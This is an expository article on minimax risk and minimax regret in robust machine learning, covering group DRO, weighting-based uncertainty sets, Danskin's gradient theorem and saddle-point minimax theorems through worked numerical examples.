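# Minimax risk and minimax regret in robust machine learning: the saddle-point formulation

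## Robust learning as a two-player game

Robust machine learning studies predictors that keep working when the data they are used on differ from their training data. Much of the field builds on an idea that statisticians took from game theory in the 1940s. It treats training as a game between a learner, who chooses a predictor, and an adversary, who then chooses the data on which that predictor does worst. The learner's best choice is the predictor whose worst result is the least bad. Researchers use this game to protect small groups within a dataset and to harden image classifiers against images altered to fool them.

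Ordinary training can produce models that do very badly on small groups. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most of the waterbirds appear over water and most of the landbirds over land, so the background is a good clue to the label even though it has nothing to do with the bird. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land. A standard image network reached an average accuracy of 97.3% on new images, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Standard models also showed gaps when recognizing blond hair in photographs of celebrities (94.8% on average, 41.1% on the worst group) and when deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts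 it or does neither (82.5% and 65.7%). Researchers call a clue like the background, which holds for most training examples but misleads on the rest, a spurious correlation.

A *loss* measures how bad a single prediction is, for instance 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, or the squared distance between a predicted and a true number. The *risk* of a predictor is its expected loss under a stated distribution of examples, so the same network can have one risk on waterbirds over land and another on the whole dataset. The *predictor class* is the set of predictors the learner can choose from, such as all linear classifiers or all settings of a network's parameters. *Empirical risk minimization* (ERM), the standard training method, chooses the predictor in that class with the lowest average loss on the training data.

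An average loss weights each group by its size, where a *group* is a subset of the examples defined in advance, such as all waterbirds on land. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images, so a network that mislabelled all of them and nothing else would still have a training accuracy of 98.8%. Correcting those errors barely lowers the average loss that ERM minimizes. If the correction adds even slightly more loss on other images than it removes, the average rises and ERM leaves the errors uncorrected.

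Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, illustrate the conflict with a majority and a minority whose labels follow different boundaries, and a classifier limited to one straight line. The ERM line correctly classifies 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority. A line chosen for its accuracy on the worst group correctly classifies 83% and 82%. They report that average accuracy rises from 77.5% to 82.5%, but those averages weight the two groups equally. If every example has equal weight instead, the ERM line is more accurate once the majority exceeds about 63% of the data.

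The bird networks failed in a somewhat different way. They labelled nearly every training image correctly in every group, so there was no trade-off between groups on the training data, and the errors appeared only on new images. ERM also permits this failure, because two predictors with the same average training loss are equally good under ERM, however differently they perform on new members of a small group.

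### A two-group example

A much smaller problem puts the trade-off into numbers. The learner must choose one number $t$, which then serves as the prediction for everybody. Outcomes in group A are always 0.1. Outcomes in group B average 0.5 and scatter around that average with a variance of 0.08. The loss is the squared error, which gives the two groups the risks

$$R_A(t) = (t-0.1)^2, \qquad R_B(t) = (t-0.5)^2 + 0.08.$$

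The example adapts one from *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022). In the paper's version, the second group is a fair coin flip with a variance of 0.25, and the learner has only two candidate numbers. The 0.08 is noise that no choice of $t$ can remove. A learner facing only group B would choose 0.5 and still have a risk of 0.08, whereas one facing only group A could reduce the risk to zero.

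Suppose that 90% of the training data come from A, and that there are enough data for the sample averages to match the true ones. ERM then minimizes

$$0.9\,(t-0.1)^2 + 0.1\,\big[(t-0.5)^2 + 0.08\big].$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $t = 0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.14$, the mean of the pooled data. Group A's risk is now 0.0016 and group B's is 0.2096, about 130 times as high. The average risk over all the data is 0.0224.

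ERM stops at $t = 0.14$ because the effects of a small increase in $t$ on A's and B's risks cancel in the average there. The increase lowers B's risk nine times as fast as it raises A's (the slopes are 0.72 and 0.08), but A has nine times as many examples.

If B shrinks to 1% of the data, ERM gives $t = 0.104$. Group B's risk rises to 0.2368 while the average risk falls to about 0.0024, so the model looks much better if only the average is measured.

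Collecting more data in the same proportions would not help, since 0.14 is already the exact minimizer. A larger predictor class would help. If the prediction could depend on the group, the learner would predict 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B, and the conflict would disappear. In many applications, the prediction cannot depend on the group. Sagawa and colleagues, for example, assume that each example's group is available during training but is not an input to the finished predictor.

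### The learner and the adversary

*Distribution shift* means that the distribution at test time differs from the one in training. In the example the mix of groups might move from 90/10 to 50/50, and the risk of $t = 0.14$ would then rise from 0.0224 to 0.1056. If only members of B turned up, it would be 0.2096. A learner who has to fix $t$ before knowing the mix may reasonably want protection against the worst of these cases, and *distributionally robust optimization* (DRO) makes that the objective:

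$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; R_Q(f).$$

Here $f$ is a predictor in the class $\mathcal{F}$, $R_Q(f)$ is its risk under the distribution $Q$, and $\mathcal{Q}$ is the *uncertainty set*, the collection of distributions that the learner wants to guard against. The inner maximum is the predictor's *worst-case risk*, meaning its highest risk under any distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$. The outer minimization selects the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk.

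In this game, the learner picks a predictor $f$ and the adversary picks $Q$. The learner loses $R_Q(f)$ and the adversary gains the same amount, so the game is *zero-sum*. The order of play matters in the formula as written, because the adversary picks $Q$ after seeing $f$. In the example, the learner picks $t$ and the adversary picks the share of group B.

The game depends on $\mathcal{Q}$, which may contain mixtures of known groups, distributions close to the training distribution, or copies of the data with slightly altered inputs. If it contains only the training distribution, the adversary has no choice and the game reduces to ordinary risk minimization. The adversary may represent a real attacker who alters images, but in the group setting it represents only the learner's ignorance of the future mix of groups.

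This way of thinking is much older than machine learning. John von Neumann published his theory of two-person zero-sum games in 1928, and Émile Borel had anticipated parts of it. In a 1939 paper, Abraham Wald studied statistical procedures whose largest risk is as small as possible, and in 1945 he recognized the statistician's problem as a von Neumann game against Nature. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) admitted that "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" anyone's risk, but he thought it perhaps not unreasonable to behave as if it did. Leonard Savage kept Wald's rule but applied it to a different quantity. In a 1951 review of Wald's book, which *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) discusses at length, he measured an act by how far its income falls short of the best income available in the true state of the world, a shortfall now called regret. In *The Foundations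 of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) preferred the word "loss" because he found "regret" too charged with emotion.

In Savage's simplest example, someone is offered an even-money bet of one unit. Declining minimizes the maximum loss, since it loses nothing. But declining has a regret of one unit if the bet would have won, and accepting has the same regret if it loses. Tossing a fair coin to decide minimizes the maximum expected regret, which is then half a unit whether the bet wins or loses. Savage thought the minimax rule had an undeserved reputation for extreme pessimism because people confused loss with regret. He did not defend it as a universal rule, though, since it recommends the same coin toss even to someone with excellent grounds for expecting to win.

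*Learning Against Nature (2026)* still uses this framing. Its decision maker does not know how the data came about and picks the belief with the smallest worst-case expected regret, with Nature as the opponent.

### Three meanings of "robust"

A predictor described as robust may have low worst-case risk, low worst-case regret, or low error on a particular test set whose distribution has shifted. A predictor can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another.

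The DRO formula uses worst-case risk, which for $t = 0.14$ is 0.2096, the risk of group B. The *regret*, or *excess risk*, of a predictor on a distribution is its risk there minus the lowest risk that any predictor in the class achieves there. For $t = 0.14$ the regret is 0.0016 on group A and 0.2096 − 0.08 = 0.1296 on group B. The noise cancels because it adds the same amount to the risk of the best predictor for that distribution.

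The subtraction matters when one group is hard for every predictor. Słowik and Bottou give the example of a group whose data come from bad cameras. Its risk is always the highest, so plain worst-case training in effect optimizes for that group alone, and small gains there can greatly increase the risk for all the others. Regret avoids this, but it leaves out unavoidable risk, which still affects people: members of group B bear the full risk of 0.2096, including the 0.08 that was unavoidable.

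The two criteria can also select different predictors, as in the two-group example. *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (Nietert and Kuhn, 2026) studies this difference in linear regression when an adversary can move the test distribution a bounded distance from the training distribution. As that distance shrinks to zero, ERM, DRO and direct minimization of worst-case regret all come within a constant factor of the best attainable regret. At a fixed distance, ERM can have arbitrarily large regret even on well-behaved problems. Minimizing worst-case regret attains the best rate, while DRO can miss it by a factor that grows with the number of inputs and outputs. With a single output, DRO attains the best rate too.

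The word "regret" has a second meaning, which causes much confusion. *Online regret* is a player's total loss over many repeated rounds minus the total loss from making the best single choice in every round. It measures how well a player learns during a game, whereas regret in the earlier sense measures how good a finished predictor is on one distribution. Both often occur in the same work. For example, Agarwal and Zhang look for the predictor with the smallest worst-case regret, and their algorithm relies on a player whose online regret stays low.

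Error on a shifted test set is the most concrete of the three, since it is a count of mistakes on examples from, say, a new hospital or a new season. A low worst-case risk limits that count only if the new distribution lies in the uncertainty set, the training loss tracks those mistakes, and results on the training data carry over to fresh examples. The bird networks did not meet the last condition. They had near-perfect training accuracy in every group but only 60.0% test accuracy on the worst group.

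Even when all the conditions are met, the predictor with the lower worst-case risk can do worse on a given shifted test set. In the two-group example, a cautious learner might choose $t = 0.35$ over ERM's $t = 0.14$, which halves the worst-case risk from 0.2096 to 0.1025. But if the share of B doubles from 10% in training to 20% at test time, the cautious choice has a risk of 0.0705, compared with 0.0432 for ERM. The cautious choice has the lower risk only when B makes up more than about 36% of the test data.

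## The worst case as a maximum over weightings

The DRO objective contains a maximum over distributions, and most sets of distributions are far too large to search one by one. The search becomes manageable when every distribution in the uncertainty set is a reweighted copy of the training distribution. Let $P_0$ be the training distribution and $P$ a possible test distribution. The *density ratio* $w(z) = dP(z)/dP_0(z)$ measures how many times as common an example $z$ is under $P$ as under $P_0$. If a group grows from 1% of the data to 50% and nothing changes inside it, each of its members has $w = 50$. The risk of a predictor $f$ with loss $\ell$ then becomes a weighted average over the training distribution:

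$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[w(z)\,\ell(f,z)\big], \qquad w(z) \ge 0, \quad \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[w(z)] = 1.$$

The last condition makes the probabilities under $P$ sum to one. Agarwal and Zhang use this identity because their learner has samples only from $P_0$. Averaging the weighted losses over those samples estimates the risk under $P$. The worst-case risk is then the largest weighted average over a set $\mathcal{W}$ of allowed weightings.

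The identity holds only if $P$ is *absolutely continuous* with respect to $P_0$, meaning that anything with zero probability under $P_0$ also has zero probability under $P$. This is because a weight multiplies a probability, so it cannot make a zero probability positive. The limit is stricter with a finite training set, because weights can only change how much the observed examples count, as Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) point out in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*. A large weight can make the 56 photographs of waterbirds on land count for half of the training loss, but if they all show ducks, reweighting them cannot add a gull.

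To compare the different sets, suppose that four equally likely examples have losses of 0, 1, 2 and 5 under a fixed predictor, so that its ordinary risk is 2. A weighting consists of four non-negative numbers that average 1. An adversary with no other restriction puts a weight of 4 on the last example and none on the others, which gives a worst-case risk of 5.

### Mixtures of known groups

In group DRO, the adversary may only change the proportions of known groups. Let $q_g$ be the share of group $g$ in the test data and $R_g(f)$ the risk within it. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, write the worst-case risk as a maximum over the *simplex*, the set of all non-negative shares that sum to one:

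$$\max_{q} \sum_g q_g R_g(f) = \max_g R_g(f).$$

The sum is linear in $q$, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the simplex, where one group has all the weight, and that maximum is the largest group risk. A bound on every group's risk therefore also bounds the risk on every mixture of the groups. The adversary gives each example in group $g$ the weight $q_g/p_g$, where $p_g$ is the group's share of the training data. At the corner for waterbirds on land, each photograph in that group has a weight of 4,795/56, or about 86.

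A version of this argument also works outside prediction. Principal component analysis summarizes data by the few directions along which they vary most, and the variance that fixed directions capture is linear in the covariance matrix. Fries, Reichstein and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-case low-rank approximations*, prove that directions chosen for the worst of several source domains are also worst-case optimal over all domains whose covariance matrix is a mixture of theirs. The full distribution of such a domain need not be a mixture. They tested this on measurements of the carbon dioxide, water vapour and energy that ecosystems exchange with the air. One of their methods, which minimizes the worst regret, raised the lowest share of variance explained in unseen regions by a median of 16.6% over 20 splits of the data. Average performance on the training regions fell by a median of 7.5%.

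In the four-point example, the worst-case risk depends on how the points are grouped, even though the predictor and its losses stay the same. The groups {0,1} and {2,5} have average losses of 0.5 and 3.5, so the worst-case risk is 3.5. If the groups are {0,5} and {1,2} instead, the averages are 2.5 and 1.5, and the worst-case risk is 2.5.

The grouping can change which predictor the learner chooses. Suppose a second predictor has a loss of 2.6 on all four examples. Its risk is 2.6 under every weighting, so the learner prefers it with the groups {0,1} and {2,5} but prefers the original predictor with the groups {0,5} and {1,2}. The choice of groups is therefore an assumption about which examples will become more common together, and the learner cannot determine the right grouping from the losses alone. If a clinic defines its groups by sex, it protects patients against a change in the proportion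 of women, but each group's average may hide high losses on a few elderly patients.

The simplex also contains extreme mixtures that may never occur. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026), a method for training language models on human preferences, keeps the shares close to the training proportions by limiting the total variation distance $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_g |q_g - p_g|$, the amount of probability moved between groups. The adversary raises the risk most by moving the permitted amount from the groups with the lowest risk to the group with the highest. If it may move 0.1 between {0,1} and {2,5}, the worst-case risk is $2 + 0.1 \times (3.5 - 0.5) = 2.3$, and the original predictor again has the lower worst-case risk. The two predictors' worst-case risks are equal when the adversary may move 0.2.

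### Capped weights

A learner without group labels can instead limit how much more common any example may become by requiring $w(z) \le B$. The adversary then gives the full weight $B$ to the largest losses until the average weight reaches 1. The worst-case risk is therefore the average loss over the worst $1/B$ of the training distribution, known in finance as *conditional value at risk*. In the four-point example with $B = 2$, the worst half has losses 2 and 5, so the worst-case risk is their average, 3.5.

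A formula gives the same value without sorting the losses:

$$\max_{0 \le w \le B,\; \mathbb{E}[w]=1} \mathbb{E}[w\,\ell] = \min_h \Big\{ h + B\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell - h)_+\big] \Big\},$$

where $(a)_+$ is $a$ if positive and 0 otherwise. To see why, take any number $h$. Since the weights average 1, the weighted risk equals $h + \mathbb{E}[w(\ell-h)]$, and the cap keeps this below $h + B\,\mathbb{E}[(\ell-h)_+]$. The two are equal when all losses above $h$ have weight $B$ and all losses below it have weight 0. In the example any $h$ between 1 and 2 works. At $h = 2$ the formula gives $2 + 2 \times 3/4 = 3.5$, whereas $h = 0$ and $h = 3$ both give 4. The formula is useful in training because the adversary's maximum has become a minimum over one number, and the learner can minimize over $f$ and $h$ together.

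*Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (Chen, Shi and Soh, 2026) describes the corners of the capped set. With $m$ equally likely points and a cap of $m/n$, each corner is the uniform distribution on some $n$ of the points. A cap of 2 on four points is therefore group DRO with all six pairs as groups. In general, a cap of $B$ covers every group that makes up at least $1/B$ of the training data, including groups nobody has defined.

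This coverage has a serious drawback when the groups are small. To include the waterbirds on land, the cap would have to be about 86. The worst-case risk would then be the average loss over the 56 training images with the largest losses. These images need not show waterbirds on land, and some may have wrong labels.

### Divergence balls

A third kind of set limits how far the weights deviate from 1 on average, as measured by an *f-divergence* $\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\phi(w)]$, where $\phi$ is a convex function with $\phi(1) = 0$. (This function is usually written $f$, but here $f$ is the predictor.) *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) studies the *ball* of all weightings whose divergence is at most a radius $\delta$. The shape of the worst weighting depends on $\phi$.

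The choice $\phi(w) = w\log w$ gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The Lagrangian, which adds the two constraints to the objective with multipliers, has a zero derivative when $\log w(z)$ equals $\ell(z)/\lambda$ plus a constant. Rescaling so that the weights average 1 gives

$$w^*(z) = \frac{e^{\ell(z)/\lambda}}{\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[e^{\ell/\lambda}]},$$

where $\lambda > 0$ is the multiplier for the radius and becomes smaller as the ball grows. The weights rise exponentially with the loss. At a radius of about 0.32, each extra unit of loss in the four-point example multiplies the weight by 1.5, and the worst-case risk is 3.56. Once the radius reaches $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, the adversary can put all the weight on the last example.

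The Pearson divergence uses $\phi(w) = (w-1)^2$, so the radius limits the variance of the weights. Let $\mu$ be the mean loss. The adversary's gain over the ordinary risk is $\mathbb{E}[(w-1)(\ell-\mu)]$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds it by the product of two standard deviations, one of the weights and one of the losses. Hence

$$\max_w \mathbb{E}[w\,\ell] = \mu + \sqrt{\delta\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}, \qquad w^*(z) = 1 + \sqrt{\frac{\delta}{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}}\,\big(\ell(z) - \mu\big).$$

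The four losses have a variance of 3.5, so a radius of 0.5 gives $2 + \sqrt{1.75} \approx 3.32$.

This formula stops holding when it would require a negative weight. The smallest loss reaches zero weight first, at $\delta = \mathrm{Var}(\ell)/(\mu - \ell_{\min})^2$, which is 0.875 in the example. Above that radius, the formula overstates the worst case. At $\delta = 3$ it gives 5.24, which is more than any single loss, while the true worst-case risk is 5. The adversary's best response there sets to zero the weights that would be negative and solves the problem again for the rest.

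| Set of weightings | Worst weights on losses 0, 1, 2, 5 | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|
| Training distribution only | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 |
| Groups {0,5} and {1,2} | 2, 0, 0, 2 | 2.5 |
| Pearson ball, δ = 0.5 | 0.24, 0.62, 1, 2.13 | 3.32 |
| Groups {0,1} and {2,5} | 0, 0, 2, 2 | 3.5 |
| Cap B = 2 | 0, 0, 2, 2 | 3.5 |
| Kullback–Leibler ball, δ ≈ 0.32 | 0.32, 0.49, 0.73, 2.46 | 3.56 |
| All weightings | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 5 |

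### The gradient of a worst-case risk

So far the predictor has been fixed. In training, the learner changes its parameters $\theta$, and the worst weights change with them. It might seem that the learner has to differentiate through the adversary's whole maximization, but a theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s makes this unnecessary. Let

$$V(\theta) = \max_{w \in \mathcal{W}} \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[w\,\ell(\theta,z)].$$

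Suppose that $\mathcal{W}$ is compact (for a finite dataset, closed and bounded) and that the loss has a continuous gradient in $\theta$. If a single weighting $w^*$ attains the maximum at $\theta$, then $V$ is differentiable there and

$$\nabla V(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[w^*(z)\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta,z)\big].$$

The learner can compute the gradient of $V$ by finding the worst weights at the current $\theta$, holding them fixed, and taking the gradient of the ordinary weighted loss. This works because the risk under the fixed weights never exceeds $V$, which is the maximum over weightings, and equals $V$ at the current $\theta$. If both are smooth there, their gradients are equal too.

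With the cap of 2, the gradient in the four-point example is the unweighted average of the gradients for the losses 2 and 5, and the other two points have no effect. With the Pearson ball, all four points contribute, with weights of 6%, 16%, 25% and 53%. The theorem does not require the loss to be convex in $\theta$, so it also covers neural networks, though there it gives only a local slope.

$V$ can have a kink where several weightings tie for the maximum. If the second loss rose from 1 to 2, the capped adversary could give its remaining weight to either of the two examples with a loss of 2. $V$ would then have a slope in each direction but possibly no gradient. Danskin's general result is that the slope in a given direction is the largest one obtained from any of the tied weightings. Such kinks matter in group DRO because lowering the worst group's risk often stops reducing the maximum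 once another group's risk is equally high.

### How large should the set be?

A small set may not contain the shift that occurs. Suppose that examples like the last one grow from 25% to 75% of the data and the other three shrink in proportion. The original predictor's risk is then 4, above its worst-case risk of 3.5 under a cap of 2. A large enough cap would have covered this shift, but a larger set also contains less plausible shifts and makes the learner more cautious. If the alternative is the constant predictor, the learner switches to it once the cap exceeds 1.3 or the Pearson radius exceeds about 0.10. This switch raises the risk by 0.6 if the test data match the training data.

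The right radius also depends on the purpose of the divergence ball, and Hu and colleagues distinguish two. Some researchers only want to guard against sampling error, so they shrink $\delta$ in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of training examples. With $\delta = c/N$ for a constant $c$, the Pearson formula becomes $\mu + \sqrt{c\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)/N}$, much like the upper end of a confidence interval for the mean loss. Guarding against a real change in distribution between training and use requires a fixed radius, because more data from the old distribution do not make the change smaller. Hu and colleagues use a fixed radius.

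They also argue that divergence balls contain too wide a variety of shifts. The adversary can reweight each input and label freely, and in classification this freedom can make the best classifier the same one that ordinary training would find.

One remedy is to let the weights depend only on the inputs, which rules out any change in how labels relate to inputs. Agarwal and Zhang note that the closed forms are then no longer available. The worst weights depend on the average loss at each input, and a dataset with one label per input gives a very poor estimate of that average. Letting the weights depend only on membership in known groups is a cruder restriction, but it keeps the mathematics simple.

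Changing the radius cannot always fix a badly shaped set, because the distance may place a misleading distribution closer to the estimate than the true one. Chen and colleagues construct an artificial example with the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. The true distribution lies at a squared distance of 0.03396 from their estimate, while a misleading one, which leaves out part of the true distribution's range, lies at 0.03329. Every ball around the estimate that contains the true distribution therefore also contains the misleading one. A different measure, which compares the distances between pairs of points within each distribution, reverses the order, so a suitable radius exists.

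### Uncertainty inside each group

Group DRO with unrestricted shares is large in one respect and very small in another. The adversary may turn the whole test set into waterbirds on land, but the waterbirds on land must look like those in training. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 relax this by combining the two kinds of uncertainty:

$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{ \sum_g q_g Q_g \;:\; q \in \text{simplex},\;\; D(Q_g, P_g) \le \varepsilon_g \text{ for every } g \Big\},$$

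where $P_g$ is the training distribution of group $g$, $Q_g$ is a shifted version of it, and $D$ is a distance between distributions. The maximum separates into two steps. For each group the adversary finds the worst $Q_g$ within the radius $\varepsilon_g$, and then picks the group whose resulting risk is highest. The corner argument still applies, with robust group risks in place of ordinary ones.

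Jo and colleagues choose a Wasserstein distance for $D$, so that the adversary can move examples as well as reweight them. Defences of image classifiers against altered images use the same idea. They measure distance in the features that the network computes just before its final layer, and they do not let the adversary change labels. A group with $n_g$ examples has radius $\varepsilon_g = \varepsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, so a group with one hundredth as many examples as another has ten times the radius.

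The experiments changed the smallest group between training and testing. In the celebrity photographs, the blond men wore no glasses in training, but all wore them in the test set. The method's worst-group accuracy was 72.1%, compared with 59.8% for group DRO. Without the change, the two scored 90.4% and 89.3%, so the wider set prevented only part of the loss in accuracy. On Waterbirds, where the waterbirds on land changed from waterfowl to seabirds, the difference was smaller, with 93.7% for the method and 91.7% for group DRO.

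A radius that shrinks as $n_g$ grows suits sampling error, but a fixed radius seems more natural for the shift in this test, because more photographs of blond men without glasses would not add any of blond men with glasses. The method may do well here because the group is small enough to have a large radius anyway.

The evidence from Konti and colleagues is weaker. They predicted whether people earn more than $50,000 from census data, with six groups defined by race and income, and changed the distribution of education between training and testing. Their combined set reached a worst-group accuracy of 61.3%, against 56.1% for group DRO, although the two results overlap given their spread over ten trials. A Wasserstein ball around the pooled data, without groups, reached only 2.9%, below ERM's 8.2%. On this dataset, using groups improved worst-group accuracy far more than allowing for uncertainty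 inside them.

Jian and Yang found nearly the opposite. Their training data consist of prompts with two candidate responses and a label for the preferred one. Besides limiting the group shares, they let the adversary perturb the prompts and reverse a fraction $\rho$ of the labels, with a separate radius for each. Reversals lie outside any set of weightings here, because every training pair has its label in the same direction. They nevertheless have a simple closed form. Let the margin $m$ measure how much more strongly the model favours the labelled response than its starting version did. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and reversing the label raises it by exactly $m$. The worst-case loss is therefore

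$$\log(1+e^{-m}) + \rho\,(m)_+.$$

Without the second term, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. When the term is included with $\rho = 0.05$, the loss is lowest at $m = \log 19 \approx 2.9$, so confidence beyond that point does not reduce it further.

They trained a language model with half a billion parameters and tested it under each type of shift. When only the group proportions changed, protection against group shift alone raised worst-group accuracy from 76.2% to just 76.8%, while protection against changed prompts alone raised it to 80.4%, and all three protections together raised it to 81.7%. Reweighting the groups may have helped so little because they came from a clustering algorithm that sorted prompts and responses by similarity, and such clusters don't necessarily separate the examples on which the model does badly from those on which it does well.

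## When the minimum and the maximum can be exchanged

In the DRO objective, the learner chooses a predictor and the adversary then chooses the weights. If the adversary chose first, the learner would know the weights before training and would minimize an ordinary weighted risk. Under some conditions the order makes no difference. A robust predictor is then also the result of ordinary training on suitably weighted data, and the difficulty is finding the weights.

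### The two orders of play

Let $R(f,w)$ be the risk of a predictor $f$ under a weighting $w$. The game has one value when the learner commits first and another when the adversary does:

$$\min_f \max_w R(f,w) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_w \min_f R(f,w).$$

The min-max value is the lowest worst-case risk that any predictor can achieve. For each weighting, a learner who knows the weights can achieve some lowest risk. The max-min value is the highest of these lowest risks, and the weighting that produces it is called the *least favourable weighting*.

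Moving second is never a disadvantage, so max-min cannot exceed min-max. To prove this, take any predictor $f$ and any weighting $w$. Then

$$\min_{f'} R(f',w) \;\le\; R(f,w) \;\le\; \max_{w'} R(f,w').$$

The left end depends only on $w$ and the right end only on $f$, so the inequality still holds when we choose $w$ to maximize the left end and $f$ to minimize the right end. This gives max-min ≤ min-max. The difference between the two is the *duality gap*. The proof assumes nothing about the loss or the sets, so it also applies to neural networks. In practice, we can use the lowest risk under any one weighting as a lower bound on the worst-case risk of every predictor.

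A *best response* is a player's optimal choice against a given choice by the opponent. A *saddle point* is a pair $(f^*, w^*)$ in which each is a best response to the other:

$$R(f^*,w) \;\le\; R(f^*,w^*) \;\le\; R(f,w^*) \qquad \text{for all } f \text{ and } w.$$

If such a pair exists, the gap is zero. The worst-case risk of $f^*$ is $R(f^*,w^*)$, so the min-max is at most this number. The lowest risk under $w^*$ is also $R(f^*,w^*)$, so the max-min is at least this number. Since the max-min cannot exceed the min-max, both equal $R(f^*,w^*)$, which is the *value* of the game. Conversely, if the gap is zero, any predictor that attains the min-max and any weighting that attains the max-min together form a saddle point.

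### The two-group example solved

In the two-group example, outcomes are always 0.1 in group A and average 0.5 in group B, with a variance of 0.08. Between 0.1 and 0.5, raising the prediction $t$ increases A's risk and lowers B's, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

$$(t-0.1)^2 = (t-0.5)^2 + 0.08 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; 0.8\,t = 0.32 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; t = 0.4.$$

Both risks are then 0.09. This is less than half of ERM's worst-case risk, but far more than group A's risk under ERM.

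If the adversary gives group B a share $q$, the learner's best response is the pooled mean, $t = 0.1 + 0.4q$, which equals 0.4 when $q = 3/4$. At $t = 0.4$ every mixture of the groups has a risk of 0.09, so the adversary gains nothing by moving away from $3/4$. The prediction 0.4 therefore forms a saddle point with the weights 1/4 on A and 3/4 on B.

The adversary's own problem gives the same answer. With the pooled mean as the prediction, the risk is

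$$\min_t R(t,q) = 0.16\,q(1-q) + 0.08\,q.$$

Its derivative, $0.24 - 0.32q$, is zero at $q = 3/4$, where the risk is 0.09.

| Share of B | Best response $t$ | Risk at that share | Worst-case risk of $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (training data) | 0.14 | 0.0224 | 0.2096 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

In every row, the third column is a lower bound on the game's value and the fourth is an upper bound. The two bounds match only at the saddle point. Equal weights, a common choice in practice, give a worst-case risk of 0.12.

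The two risks are equal at the saddle point because the adversary would otherwise move weight to the group with higher risk. At a saddle point of any group DRO problem, all groups with positive weight have the same risk, and no group has a higher one.

Noise can push a group to that extreme. If B's variance is $v$ instead of 0.08, the least favourable share is $q = \tfrac12 + v/0.32$, which reaches 1 at $v = 0.16$. At that variance and above, the learner predicts 0.5 and ignores group A, whose risk stays at 0.16 however noisy B becomes. This is the problem with the bad cameras, and it is why Słowik and Bottou subtract a constant from each group's risk before taking the maximum.

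The weights also measure how much each group's noise affects the game's value. B's weight is 3/4, so a small reduction in B's variance lowers the value by about three quarters of that reduction. Cutting the variance from 0.08 to 0.07 lowers the value from 0.09 to 0.0827, a drop of 0.0073, which is close to the predicted 0.0075. If better measurements could reduce the noise in only one group, the weights would help to decide which group to measure better.

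Here the adversary maximizes the variance of the pooled outcomes. Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid generalized this result in a 2004 paper on game theory and maximum entropy. They treat the lowest attainable risk on a distribution as its entropy. This is the variance for squared error and Shannon entropy, the usual measure of unpredictability, for logarithmic loss. Under suitable conditions, the least favourable distribution is the one with the highest entropy in the uncertainty set, and the best response to it is robust. This gives a reason for the old rule of choosing the maximum-entropy distribution among all those that fit the known facts, because that forecast has the smallest worst-case logarithmic loss.

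### The minimax theorems

Von Neumann's minimax theorem covers games in which each player has finitely many choices and may randomize among them. Suppose that a table lists the risk $A_{ij}$ of predictor $i$ on group $j$. If the learner draws predictor $i$ with probability $p_i$ and the adversary gives group $j$ a share $q_j$, the expected risk is $\sum_{i,j} p_i A_{ij} q_j$, and

$$\min_p \max_q \sum_{i,j} p_i A_{ij} q_j = \max_q \min_p \sum_{i,j} p_i A_{ij} q_j.$$

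Most learners choose from infinitely many predictors and do not randomize. Maurice Sion's theorem of 1958 covers many of these cases. It gives equal values if

- the learner's parameters and the adversary's weightings both form convex sets, and at least one of the sets is compact;
- the payoff is continuous, convex in the parameters and concave in the weights.

Sion's own conditions are slightly weaker. He assumes semicontinuity rather than continuity, and quasiconvexity and quasiconcavity rather than convexity and concavity. If both sets are compact, a saddle point also exists.

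A weighted risk is linear in the weights, so the required concavity always holds. For a finite dataset, the mixtures of groups, capped weights and divergence balls described earlier are also convex and compact. The remaining conditions concern the predictor. The loss is convex in the parameters for a linear model with squared error or cross-entropy, but generally not for a neural network.

Changing the two-group example slightly shows why the sets' convexity matters. If the adversary may choose only pure A or pure B, not a mixture, the lowest risks on the two groups are 0 and 0.08, so max-min falls to 0.08. Min-max stays at 0.09, since every predictor's risk is highest on one of the pure groups. Allowing mixtures therefore does not change the robust predictor, but it gives the adversary a weighting under which that predictor minimizes risk.

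Now suppose that the adversary may mix, but the learner may predict only 0.1 or 0.5. The worst-case risks of these predictions are 0.24 and 0.16, so min-max is 0.16. If the adversary commits first, its best choice is equal shares, which give either prediction a risk of 0.12, so max-min is 0.12. The squared error is still convex, but there is a gap of 0.04 because the learner can no longer choose a prediction between 0.1 and 0.5.

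Without compactness, the players may have no best choices. Consider a game in which each player names a whole number and the learner loses one unit if the adversary's number is larger. The player who commits first can lose with near certainty, even by drawing the number at random, because the other player can name one that is almost always larger. The gap between the minimax and maximin losses is therefore one unit.

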